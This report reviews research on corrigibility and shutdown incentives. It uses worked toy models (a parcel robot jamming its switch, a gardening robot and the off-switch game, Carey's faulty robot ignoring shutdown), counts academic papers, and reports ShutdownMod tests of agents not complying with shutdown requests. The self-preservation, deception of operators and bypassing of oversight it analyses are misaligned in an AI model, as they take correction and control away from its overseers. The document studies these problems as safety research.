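# Research on corrigibility and shutdown incentives in academic machine learning: how little there is, and why

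## What is corrigibility, and why might an agent resist being switched off?

An AI system is corrigible if it tolerates or assists its operators' attempts to correct it, modify it or switch it off. Ordinary software is corrigible without being designed to be, because an engineer who finds a bug can stop the program, edit it and start it again. Systems that plan could be harder to correct. A system that chooses actions by how well they serve an objective may score better by staying on than by shutting down, and if it is able to jam its off switch, doing so may be the highest-scoring action.

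Using an off-switch as a safeguard is an old idea. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a 1951 radio address in which Alan Turing imagined keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". The term "corrigibility" dates only from October 2014, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies risks from advanced AI, introduced it in a paper written with a researcher from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the announcement, *New paper* (2014), MIRI called corrigibility a new problem area in "Friendly AI research", its phrase for work on keeping very capable AI beneficial.

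### A robot that gains by jamming its switch

Much of the work on the subject uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning (RL), which trains an agent by trial and error to obtain more reward. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and reward is a number that the designer attaches to each step. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a single game of chess, after which the experimenter resets everything. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later and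 0.81 if it comes two steps later.

Take a robot that sorts parcels and earns 1 per step, with a discount factor of 0.9. If nobody interferes, staying on is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

Now suppose an operator decides to shut the robot down after this step. If the robot complies, it receives a reward of 1 for this step and nothing afterward. If it can instead disable the switch, for a penalty of 2, and carry on sorting, it receives 10 − 2 = 8, so the policy that obtains the most reward disables the switch.

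This calculation doesn't assume that the robot wants to survive. The robot is rewarded only for sorting parcels, not for staying on. Shutdown would lose it 9 points of future sorting, while jamming the switch loses it 2 points, so it comes out 7 points ahead by jamming the switch. Those 7 points are its shutdown incentive, meaning the gain or loss, by the agent's own objective, from preventing or causing its shutdown.

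The result depends on the numbers and is easy to reverse. If disabling the switch used up more than 9 units of reward, the robot would do better to comply. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying on is worth only 2 and resisting is worth 0, so complying is better (the break-even factor is two thirds). If the episode ends after this step anyway, the robot has no future sorting to protect. If the operator has not yet decided and will press the switch with probability *p*, leaving it alone is worth 10 − 9*p*, so giving up 2 to disable it makes sense only when *p* is above about 22%. A robot that loses 1 per step faces a future worth −10 and would gain 9 from shutdown, which gives it a reason to get the switch pressed.

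The robot has the same incentive to resist modification. Suppose the operator plans to retrain it to stack shelves. Its current objective counts sorted parcels, and it would sort none after retraining, so accepting the change is again worth 1, while blocking it is worth 8 after the same deduction as before.

### The informal argument

The argument that an agent might resist being switched off predates the term "corrigibility". Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, made it in a conference talk in March 2008, using a chess robot as his example. He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and however the system is built. A chess robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so it would rate actions that let someone turn it off very low. According to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), "It will act strongly to try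 and prevent that."

An agent can have a goal without being a maximiser, so Omohundro used the expected utility theorem from economics to connect the two. Roughly, an agent is open to exploitation if its choices are not consistent with maximising some utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. His example was a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who drives in circles, wasting time and energy. He argued that a system able to rewrite itself would have reason to remove such faults and would end up close to the economist's rational agent.

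Omohundro later reduced the point to a single sentence about chess in his post *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). In the post, he recalled that he had expected listeners to accept the problem and start thinking about safe designs, but some of them stood up, red in the face, and screamed.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that some intermediate goals make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Staying in operation is one of these goals. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. People feel no urge to file tax returns, for example, but many of their other plans depend on doing so. Bostrom also noted that survival in the ordinary sense may matter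 little to software, because a program that can copy itself loses nothing when one copy is deleted if another continues to pursue the same goal.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention critics who see no reason for an AI to resist shutdown unless someone programs self-preservation into it. The parcel robot is a counterexample, because it resists without any such programming. But some versions of the argument that an agent will resist shutdown claim too much. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, describes disabling the off-switch as a "necessary subgoal" of fetching coffee, and the robot with a discount factor of 0.5 shows that it need not be. The philosopher David Thorstad identifies a larger gap in the argument. An agent may have several goals, and Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that what serves one of them need not serve the whole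 set. For instance, respect for human preferences might conflict with self-preservation. If the parcel robot were fined 8 for overriding its operator, resisting would be worth 0, less than the 1 for complying.

The informal argument gives a reason to expect an incentive to resist shutdown in an agent with a single objective, a long horizon and the means to interfere, but Thorstad is right that it leaves open how many agents, or how many objectives, fit that description. Power-seeking theorems are attempts to replace "a wide range" with a claim one can check. They prove that, under stated conditions, most reward functions favour keeping options open.

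### The 2015 definition

Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, with Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, presented their paper at a workshop in Austin in January 2015. Under the definition that Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) gave in *Corrigibility*, a corrigible agent meets at least four requirements:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
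2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least to report the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents.

The parcel robot can fail each of these requirements separately. If it jams the switch, it fails to tolerate shutdown. If it leaves the switch alone but reports a false parcel count so that the operator sees no reason to press it, it deceives the operator. If it notices a frayed wire behind the switch and keeps sorting, it neglects a repair. And if it hands its work to a second robot that has no switch, it may shut down promptly when told to, while the sorting continues outside anyone's control.

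Soares and colleagues did not think the software of their day had such problems. Simple agents are easy to program to stop at the press of a button, they wrote, but an agent with enough autonomy and general intelligence may consider disabling the code or talking the programmers out of pressing the button. They wanted to build an agent that never has an incentive to resist shutdown, rather than one that has the incentive but cannot act on it. They distrusted fixes like the fine of 8. They thought an agent penalized for deception would still have a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the penalty doesn't cover, and compared such a fix to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They examined several proposals, including utility indifference (adjusting the objective so that the agent expects the same value whether or not it shuts down), and concluded that none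 yet met all their requirements.

Later authors have defined corrigibility differently. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, require the agent to follow a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing them. Thorstad considers only something close to the first 2015 requirement, leaving aside deception, repair and preservation. He does not fault an agent for encouraging its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. A result about a shutdown button may therefore cover only one part of corrigibility in the 2015 sense.

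### Incentives, behaviour and broken switches

A shutdown incentive is a property of an objective and a set of available actions, so anyone can calculate it on paper, as with the 8 and the 1. Shutdown resistance is observed behavior in which a system continues or interferes after someone tells it to stop. Either can occur without the other. For example, a parcel robot may have a strong incentive to jam its off switch but still shut down on schedule every time because its arm cannot reach the switch.

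Language models sometimes fail to comply with shutdown requests for reasons that may have little to do with self-preservation. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded sessions of AI agents working on programming and command-line tasks, and ran 63,000 such tests on seven models. The agents failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on a benchmark of software bugs, 3.6% on a benchmark of command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded conversations with developers. Of the non-compliant responses on the command-line tasks, 38.6% described the request as suspicious, a reaction that is sensible only if the request is forged. In another case, the request warned that the budget for processing text was nearly used up and ordered a halt, and the model Kimi K3 replied that it had to apply the fix quickly before the budget ran out. That looks more like a misreading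 of the request than an attempt to avoid being switched off.

Such explanations do not cover every case. In the developer conversations, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the agent had checked the request's signature and received confirmation that it was genuine. Still, Biyani and colleagues caution that an agent's stated reasons do not establish its underlying motivation. Showing that an incentive caused the resistance takes more evidence than a count of refusals.

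Sometimes a system keeps running because its off switch is missing, broken or unused. *The Law of Stop* (2026), by the law professor Oren Perez, describes an escalator in Massachusetts where riders passed a trapped man for more than twenty minutes and nobody pressed the marked stop button. Perez also had two language models from different laboratories classify some 1,400 reports of harm from AI systems. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 reports he kept, nobody and nothing stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, physical and agentic systems mostly lacked the technical capacity for one, while for informational, economic and societal harms, what was missing was mostly legal authority. These shares are rough, because language models did the sorting. They also don't measure resistance, since a vehicle that lacks a remote stop is not resisting shutdown. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk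 systems to have a "stop" button or a similar procedure, which addresses missing switches but does not change the objective of an agent that would gain by disabling one.

### Three claims about the research

People who say that academic machine learning has barely studied corrigibility and shutdown incentives are claiming that there are few papers on the subject, that most of those papers come from safety-motivated groups, and that RL researchers outside those groups rarely take it up.

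The number of papers on a subject does not determine who writes them. A few dozen papers might come evenly from every kind of laboratory, and thousands might come mostly from safety-motivated groups. The claim about RL researchers is the hardest to check, partly because it concerns work they did not do and partly because the same mathematics may appear under a different name.

In this report, a group is safety-motivated if its paper, employer or funder states the aim of reducing large-scale risk from advanced AI. Mainstream machine-learning academia means university researchers who publish at general machine-learning venues without stating that aim. Both definitions rely on stated aims because readers can't infer researchers' motives from their proofs.

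MIRI is easy to classify, but Stuart Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley, is not. The off-switch paper's four authors all held posts there, though one of them, Pieter Abbeel, was also at OpenAI. Russell co-wrote a standard textbook of the field, and by employer the group is as academic as any. Yet the paper's opening sentence is about mitigating the risk from a misbehaving AI system. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, also list the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley, among the prominent institutions for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that equals or exceeds people across a wide variety of cognitive tasks). They list their own employer, the Australian National University, as well. A university affiliation does not settle the classification even within Berkeley, where Everitt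 and colleagues say another research agenda's connection to AGI "has all but vanished".

Judged by its stated aims, the off-switch paper is safety-motivated work, and university researchers wrote it. It supports the claim about who writes these papers if it is counted as safety work, but weakens the claim that academics have stayed away if it is counted as academic work. The literature is small enough that reclassifying a handful of Berkeley papers can change the conclusion.

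## How much research on corrigibility has been published, and by whom?

Bibliometric studies (counts and classifications of publications) that cover AI safety show that corrigibility is a very small subject, but not exactly how small. Of five such studies, only one included a separate search for corrigibility, and its data stop at 2019. The other four provide indirect evidence through the size of the surrounding field, the categories that might include a paper on shutdown, and the institutions that publish most.

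### Theory about agents at the main conferences

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) classifies 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted for their main tracks between 2020 and 2025. About three quarters of the papers come from four general machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI). Of the other six conferences, three cover language processing and three cover AI and society. Silva and Oduro wanted to know whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black communities, and they found no safety paper whose abstract names those communities. They had to sort the whole field to answer that question, so their figures are useful for other questions too.

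They defined AI safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. The definition fits 2,182 papers, about 3% of the total. The number rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the papers accepted that year) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Of all the safety papers, 97.1% appeared at the machine-learning and language conferences. These conferences now accept many safety papers, so a general unwillingness to accept them can't explain a shortage of papers on shutdown in the last few years.

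Three topics other than corrigibility make up 72% of the 2,182 papers: interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model (761 papers); red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses (422); and training models to behave as intended (398). The three categories closest to corrigibility have 53 papers in total, or about one in 1,300 of all the papers classified. Of these, 37 are in "Agent foundations and alignment theory", the most theoretical category and the one most likely to include a proof about an off-switch. Another 14 are on scheming and deception, and 2 are on control, which covers ways of constraining a model's harmful behavior. Many of the 53 may have nothing to do with shutdown.

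The number of agent foundations papers hardly changed between 2020 and 2025, going from 6 to about 8, with an average of just under 6 a year (23 in total) in the four years between. Over the same period, the total number of safety papers grew 38-fold, from 34 to 1,282, so agent foundations fell from 17.6% of them to 0.6%. Silva writes that it "almost disappeared", which is true of its share but not of its output. The conferences also grew, and agent foundations went from about one in 1,160 of all accepted papers to one in 2,520. A handful of people could produce this many papers, and the category could vanish if a few of them changed topic.

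Safety papers also typically use empirical evidence rather than proofs. Silva found that 93.8% of them rely on automated metrics such as benchmark scores, 37.6% analyze the internals of models and 21.4% design attacks (one paper can do all three). Only about 1% study people, 0.8% draw on deployed systems and 0.4% audit a system. A theorem about when a robot leaves its off-switch alone needs none of these methods. The ShutdownMod experiments, which count refusals, are much closer to the typical safety paper.

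### What the conference count misses

The 19 safety categories don't include corrigibility, so the count of 37 papers could be too high or too low. Some of those papers, perhaps most, concern other parts of the theory. Papers on shutdown may be classified under scalable oversight (113 papers on how people can supervise systems that may outperform them), under multi-agent safety (19 papers), or outside the safety class.

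The choice of venues excludes more work. Silva covers only the main tracks of ten conferences, which leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. The ten conferences do not include UAI or IJCAI, two general AI conferences. Soares and colleagues presented *Corrigibility*, the paper that named the subject, at a workshop attached to AAAI in 2015. AAAI is one of the ten conferences, but the study would have missed the paper even if it had covered 2015, because it excludes workshops.

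A language model classified the papers using only their titles and abstracts, which can miss relevant work. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an agent that decides at each step whether to act or ask, and presents this model as a generalization of the off-switch game. The body discusses corrigibility at several points and treats shutdown as one possible outcome of asking. The abstract covers human control, autonomy and deferring to people, but contains neither "corrigibility" nor "shutdown". A classifier that saw only the abstract could reasonably file the paper under scalable oversight or multi-agent safety.

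Silva checked the labels by running a second language model on samples of the papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics, and 85% of the time on which group of topics it belonged to. They agreed less reliably on whether safety was a main concern of the paper or a side note. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.46 on that question, partly because safety was labeled a main concern in most papers, which makes chance agreement high. One author then reviewed 131 disagreements by hand and sided with the original label in 96 of them. Errors at this rate make little difference to the total of 2,182 papers, but they could greatly change the count for a category of 37, and a count of 2 is too small to rely on.

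The definition of safety makes a bigger difference than the errors. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broader definition that includes robustness and explainability. Of the papers they called safety, Silva could match 1,882, and had classed only 27.3% of these as safety, 31.0% as reliability of narrower systems, and 32.1% as general machine learning. Some of the papers in the general class use safety vocabulary in a different sense, as in conservative reinforcement learning. For example, an RL paper might be about a factory robot that workers often pause during training, and aim only to stop the pauses from spoiling what the robot learns. That paper would be about interruption, but it could easily be classed as general machine learning, where nobody looking for corrigibility would find it.

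### Searches for corrigibility by name

*AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) is the only study with a separate search for corrigibility research. Its authors, from the University of Zagreb, searched three publication databases for work from 1985 to 2019. For this topic, they searched for "AI" and "risk" together with either "interruptibility" or "corrigibility". They adjusted each of their queries until about 90% of a sample of the results was relevant.

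They plotted the topic on a chart of low-volume subjects and wrote that interruptibility gets less attention than other topics and is more of a long-term research goal. Their list of existing surveys has eight entries for interpretability, five for adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model) and one for interruptibility, the 2015 *Corrigibility* paper. That paper introduced the problem, so there was little or no literature for it to survey. Reinforcement learning, the framework in which most theory about shutdown is written, is also missing from their table of eleven popular techniques in AI safety research, which includes classification, forecasting and decision trees. The wider field therefore made relatively little use of reinforcement learning up to 2019.

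The query would miss a paper that discusses off-switches or shutdown without using either of the two technical words. It could also include papers that mention corrigibility only in passing, because it ran on every field of the database records. Juric and colleagues list overestimation and underestimation by the queries among their limitations. Still, these errors would have to be very large to make a popular topic look like one of the smallest on the chart.

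A later review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), reached a similar result by reading papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh began with 2,666 results from two databases and added 117 papers by following citations from eleven influential works. Their search closed on November 1, 2023. After screening, they kept 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them into eight types of risk. The most common type was noise and outliers in data, and the rarest was "undesirable behavior". Corrigibility is only part of that last category, which also includes agents that rewrite their own code, agents that tamper with their reward signal, and papers on existential risk.

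Reinforcement learning is prominent in this review, unlike in the Zagreb study. Safe RL is one of four clusters that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found when they mapped which terms occur together. Work in that cluster mostly deals with controlling agents under constraints in uncertain environments, and with questions such as stability and how much data an algorithm needs. RL researchers had therefore written a number of safety papers by 2023, but shutdown was not one of their main topics. Only about 10% of the 383 papers in the review presented theoretical algorithms with analytical proofs, often without any experiments.

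Research on corrigibility, or the category nearest to it, comes out very small under both a broad and a narrow definition of AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, who argue that AI safety is much broader than existential risk, included everything from noisy labels to privacy. Silva used the narrow definition that AI companies follow, in order to criticize it. The shared result is more credible because the two counts had different aims.

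A fifth study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), does not count corrigibility research separately. It covers papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, and classes 1,178 of them as work on safety and reliability. Strauss and colleagues found most of the papers by searching for terms such as "language model" and "transformer", which excludes most theory about abstract agents. They also ran keyword searches for eight neglected areas, including medicine, finance and copyright, but not for shutdown.

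| Study | What it covers | Nearest match to corrigibility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | Indexed literature, 1985–2019 | A query for "interruptibility" or "corrigibility" | One of the low-volume topics |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 383 safety papers, to November 2023 | "Undesirable behavior" | Rarest of eight risk types |
| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | "Corrigibility" and "shutdown problem", two of 114 safety keywords | No separate count |
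| Strauss and colleagues | 1,178 safety and reliability papers on generative AI, January 2020 to March 2025 | None | No count |
| Silva | 2,182 safety papers from ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Agent foundations and alignment theory | 37 papers |

Counting the corrigibility papers at the big conferences would not take much more work. Roytburg and Miller filtered papers with a language model and told it to treat corrigibility as part of AI safety, so papers on it should be among the 6,442. They promise to release the filtered data once their paper is accepted, and Silva makes a similar promise. Anyone could then search the titles and abstracts for "corrigibility", although this would miss papers like *The Oversight Game*.

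### How the searches select for motive

These studies are better evidence that the literature is small than that safety-motivated groups wrote it, because several of them select papers partly by motive. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded any paper whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI. Juric and colleagues required the word "risk". Silva dropped papers in which safety was only a side note. The imaginary paper about the factory robot could fail all three tests, although it is the kind of mainstream work that would count against the claim about authorship.

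Wanting a classifier to cope with noisy labels is enough to pass Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's test, but it has little to do with large-scale risk from advanced AI. Their 383 papers therefore include many by people who would not count as safety-motivated in this report's sense. Corrigibility was rare in those papers too, which is some evidence that researchers with ordinary engineering concerns about safety seldom took it up, at least under that name.

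The published total understates how much work people have done, because some of it is unpublished or published only informally. Juric and colleagues remark that a lot of interesting AI safety research appears only in preprints, or in blog posts and their comments, and that MIRI had decided not to publish most of its work, for security reasons. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which they describe as central to discussion in some communities. The missing work comes largely from safety-motivated groups. University researchers, whose careers depend on peer-reviewed papers, are less likely to leave a result in a comment thread. Counting the forums would raise the total and would probably also raise those groups' share of it.

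### Universities, companies and co-authors

Universities write most of the papers in the wider field of AI safety. Of the 1,178 safety and reliability papers that Strauss and colleagues collected, 795 came from six universities and 383 from five companies. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for this work than any of the universities. For generative AI research in general, Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for joint papers and found that the companies averaged 78 citations a paper and the universities 22.

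Companies favor research on training models to behave well and testing them before release. Strauss and colleagues attribute this partly to commercial incentives and partly to what they call "x-risk" ideology, meaning a concern with existential risk. They say this thinking spread through the companies and later reached universities through centers such as Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but their data on papers and citations do not test that history. Berkeley is also hard to classify, because they count its papers as academic but describe one of its centers as a channel for safety ideas.

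Roytburg and Miller provide the nearest available evidence on whether corrigibility researchers mainly write papers with one another. They built a network of 4,564 authors with at least two papers each on AI safety or AI ethics, and linked any two who had written a paper together. Of these links, 83.1% connected people in the same field. Connections between the two fields ran through very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random.

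Roytburg and Miller call the two communities deeply insular, but the separation looks weaker on some of their other measures. Just over half of the authors in the network (2,328) had matched keywords from both lists, so the two groups overlap. At five steps, only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers could reach each other, slightly less than the share for safety–ethics pairs. Ethics research seems to be loosely connected internally as well as distant from safety.

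The larger difficulty in using the network to learn who studies corrigibility is that it compares safety with ethics and leaves out the rest of machine learning. Its safety keywords include "interpretability", "validation" and "distributional shift", so many of its safety researchers probably do work that is familiar in any machine-learning department. Testing the claim about RL researchers would require measuring how often people who publish on shutdown co-author papers with people who work on RL for other reasons. None of the five studies does this. Strauss and colleagues do report surprisingly little co-authorship between the companies and universities they studied, although they add that researchers constantly move between the two.

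### Deciding which papers count

Counting papers by hand would avoid the problems with keywords and abstracts, but the total would depend heavily on the rule for including a paper. One reasonable rule is to count only papers mainly about an AI agent's incentive or disposition toward shutdown, interruption or modification. *Corrigibility* and the off-switch paper clearly qualify, but Perez's study of missing stop buttons does not, because it is not about how a system would respond to one. A strict reader would also leave out Omohundro and Bostrom, for whom staying switched on is only one example among several. The ShutdownMod experiments qualify only because the rule covers dispositions as well as incentives.

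The total also depends on which kinds of publication are counted. Counting only journals and main conference tracks would exclude the 2015 paper *Corrigibility*. Including preprints and blog posts would make the total much larger, and most of the additions would come from safety-motivated authors. Because the literature is so small, two careful people could reach quite different totals without either making a mistake.

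The authors are no easier to classify, and the Berkeley off-switch paper is not the only awkward case. Overman and Bayati are both at Stanford's Graduate School of Business, an unexpected place for corrigibility research. Their main concern is closer to an ordinary management problem than to a robot disabling its off switch. They call this passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on an agent too much or can no longer keep up with its decisions.

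Even so, the introduction to *The Oversight Game* warns that loss of control could be irreversible and could lead to catastrophes that threaten humanity's existence, so by its stated aims the paper is safety-motivated. Someone who read only the abstract might well have classed it as mainstream, because the abstract mentions a "central safety challenge" but no catastrophe. The paper shows that university researchers outside the well-known safety groups do sometimes take up the subject. These two researchers drew on the safety literature, building on the off-switch game and citing the 2015 paper for the idea of corrigibility.

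Other university work includes a 2017 paper from EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, on interrupting several learning agents at once, and a 2025 paper on corrigible agents by Nayebi at Carnegie Mellon. These papers show that academics have not ignored the subject completely. Whether they are also evidence against the claim about motives depends on their stated aims and funding.

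## When does a rational agent let a human switch it off?

The parcel robot resists shutdown because its objective is fixed. It counts only sorted parcels, so an operator reaching for the switch gives it no reason to treat sorting as a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot whose objective is to do whatever is best for the human, without knowing exactly what that is. A human who knows what she wants would switch this robot off only if its next action would make her worse off. Her pressing the switch is therefore evidence that stopping would serve the robot's own objective better than continuing.

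This is a small case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework that the same four researchers had introduced in 2016. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out a reward function from someone's behavior. In CIRL, a human and a robot share one reward function, but only the human knows what it is, so the robot has to learn it from her behavior while helping her. (Fern and others had already modeled an assistant that infers a user's hidden goal.)

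### What waiting is worth

The off-switch game has one round. The robot is considering a single action, which would be worth U to the human. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

1. It can act without asking, for instance by disabling the switch. The result is worth U.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can announce the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

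Suppose a gardening robot is about to cut down an old tree. From what it knows of the owner, felling the tree is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2,

which is better than switching itself off. If the robot waits, the owner lets it go ahead when felling the tree is worth +10 and stops it when felling the tree is worth −10. Waiting is therefore worth

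0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6,

and the robot's incentive to wait is 6 − 2 = 4.

This incentive is never negative if the human is rational, meaning that she always picks the better outcome for herself. Her choice turns an action worth U into an outcome worth max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. Without her, the robot has to choose between acting and switching off using only the expected value of U, written E[U], so it gets max(E[U], 0). The incentive to wait is the difference:

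E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as both E[U] and 0, so the difference between that average and the larger of the two cannot be negative. The difference is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. Greater confidence, short of certainty, shrinks the difference but does not eliminate it. If the robot were 99% sure that the owner wanted the tree gone, acting would be worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9.

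A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting. If it knows that felling the tree is worth +10, acting and waiting are both worth 10. If it knows that felling the tree is worth −10, it can switch itself off and get 0, the same as it would get by waiting. Any chance that the owner will make a mistake then makes waiting worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain of U has a reason to bypass the human unless she is perfectly rational.

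The result also requires the human's decision to depend on U. If the owner decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth 1 and acting 2, so the robot would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a shutdown to a lightning strike. The robot has no reason to leave itself exposed to lightning, because lightning carries no information about what the human wants.

One limitation, which they acknowledge, is that the robot in their game can learn about U only from the human's decision. Suppose the gardening robot could also read the owner's diary. It could disable its switch, find out from the diary whether she wants the tree gone, and then decide. This would be worth 6, the same as waiting. It would be worth more than waiting if the owner sometimes makes mistakes but the diary is always accurate. The incentive of 4 comes from the information in her answer, so it disappears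 once the robot can get the same information elsewhere.

### Humans who make mistakes

Now suppose that the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether or not she wants the tree gone. Waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−10) = 6 − 10*e*.

If she errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5. At 40% it is worth 2, the same as acting, so the agent has no incentive to wait. By Bayes' rule, there is then a 50% chance that she wants the tree gone even though she refused. If she errs more often than that, felling the tree has the higher expected value even after she refuses.

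The more confident the robot is, the more reliable its owner must be for waiting to be worthwhile. If the robot gives +10 a probability *p* of at least one half, waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e* and acting is worth 20*p* − 10. Waiting is better only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, which means the owner's error rate must be lower than the robot's chance of being wrong. A robot that is 99% sure would act without waiting for an owner who errs 2% of the time.

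People are more likely to make mistakes when little is at stake, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model of human error with that property. The human lets the robot go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where β measures how unreliable she is. When β is close to 0 she almost never errs, and when it is very large she might as well toss a coin. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to wait is

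σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ is the rate at which her probability of approval rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions follow U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example where the second term is larger, in which a self-driving car takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler has little idea, so showing the child an off-switch would be irresponsible.

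The normal distribution and the error curve are mathematically convenient but not always realistic. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) dropped both and allowed the robot any belief and the human any pattern of mistakes. They represent an unreliable human as a rational one who, with some probability, has the opposite preferences. This works because the human has only two options, so every mistake means choosing the worse one. The robot's best move then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when it is good, its average value when it is bad, and the human's reliability in each of the two cases.

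In this example, an overcautious owner gives the robot more reason to avoid oversight than a careless one does. If the owner wrongly refuses with probability *r* and wrongly approves with probability *s*, waiting is worth 6 − 6*r* − 4*s*. An owner who approves everything lowers this to 2, the same as acting, so carelessness alone never gives the robot a reason to bypass her. But even if she never approves an unwanted felling, the robot does better by acting without waiting once she refuses more than two thirds of the fellings she wants.

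Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find it counterintuitive to treat a person who makes mistakes as someone who wants the worst outcome. With only two options, the arithmetic is the same either way, so this objection is mostly about interpretation. Their more serious objection is that the robot in Wängberg's version never learns the human's preferences, although learning them is the purpose of CIRL.

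### Errors in the robot's own model

The calculations so far assume that the robot has an accurate model of what the human might want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines faulty models, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left to future work. In Carey's games, the human recommends an action at each step and the robot decides whether to follow it. One action is a gamble worth 2 − 52θ to her, where θ describes her preferences and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The gamble is therefore worth either 2 or −50, while a safe alternative is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error and the robot unknowingly calculates with 2 + 52θ instead.

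A faulty robot takes the gamble whatever the human recommends, because it calculates that the gamble yields 2 or 54, both more than 1. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the human then loses 50, which lowers her average result by 2.5. No outcome yields more than 2 for her, so she can expect to lose overall, whatever she recommends.

Carey then let the human order a shutdown after the first step, and the faulty robot ignored the order. The robot assumed that the human recommended the best action more than 99% of the time, and it was still uncertain about θ, and so about how good the action was. But continuing looked better than stopping under both values of θ, so nothing the human did could change the robot's decision.

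The same error would be just as damaging in the garden example. If a programmer typed +10 where −10 belonged, the robot would expect to gain 10 from felling the tree no matter what the owner preferred. Asking an owner who sometimes makes mistakes would then look slightly worse to the robot than acting, even though the true values would still be 2 for acting and 6 for asking. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the robot's beliefs about U are correct given its evidence.

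One remedy is to hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order. In Carey's game, the human can then recommend the safe action and order a shutdown at the next step. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route that avoids the button, it takes that route and she again loses 50.

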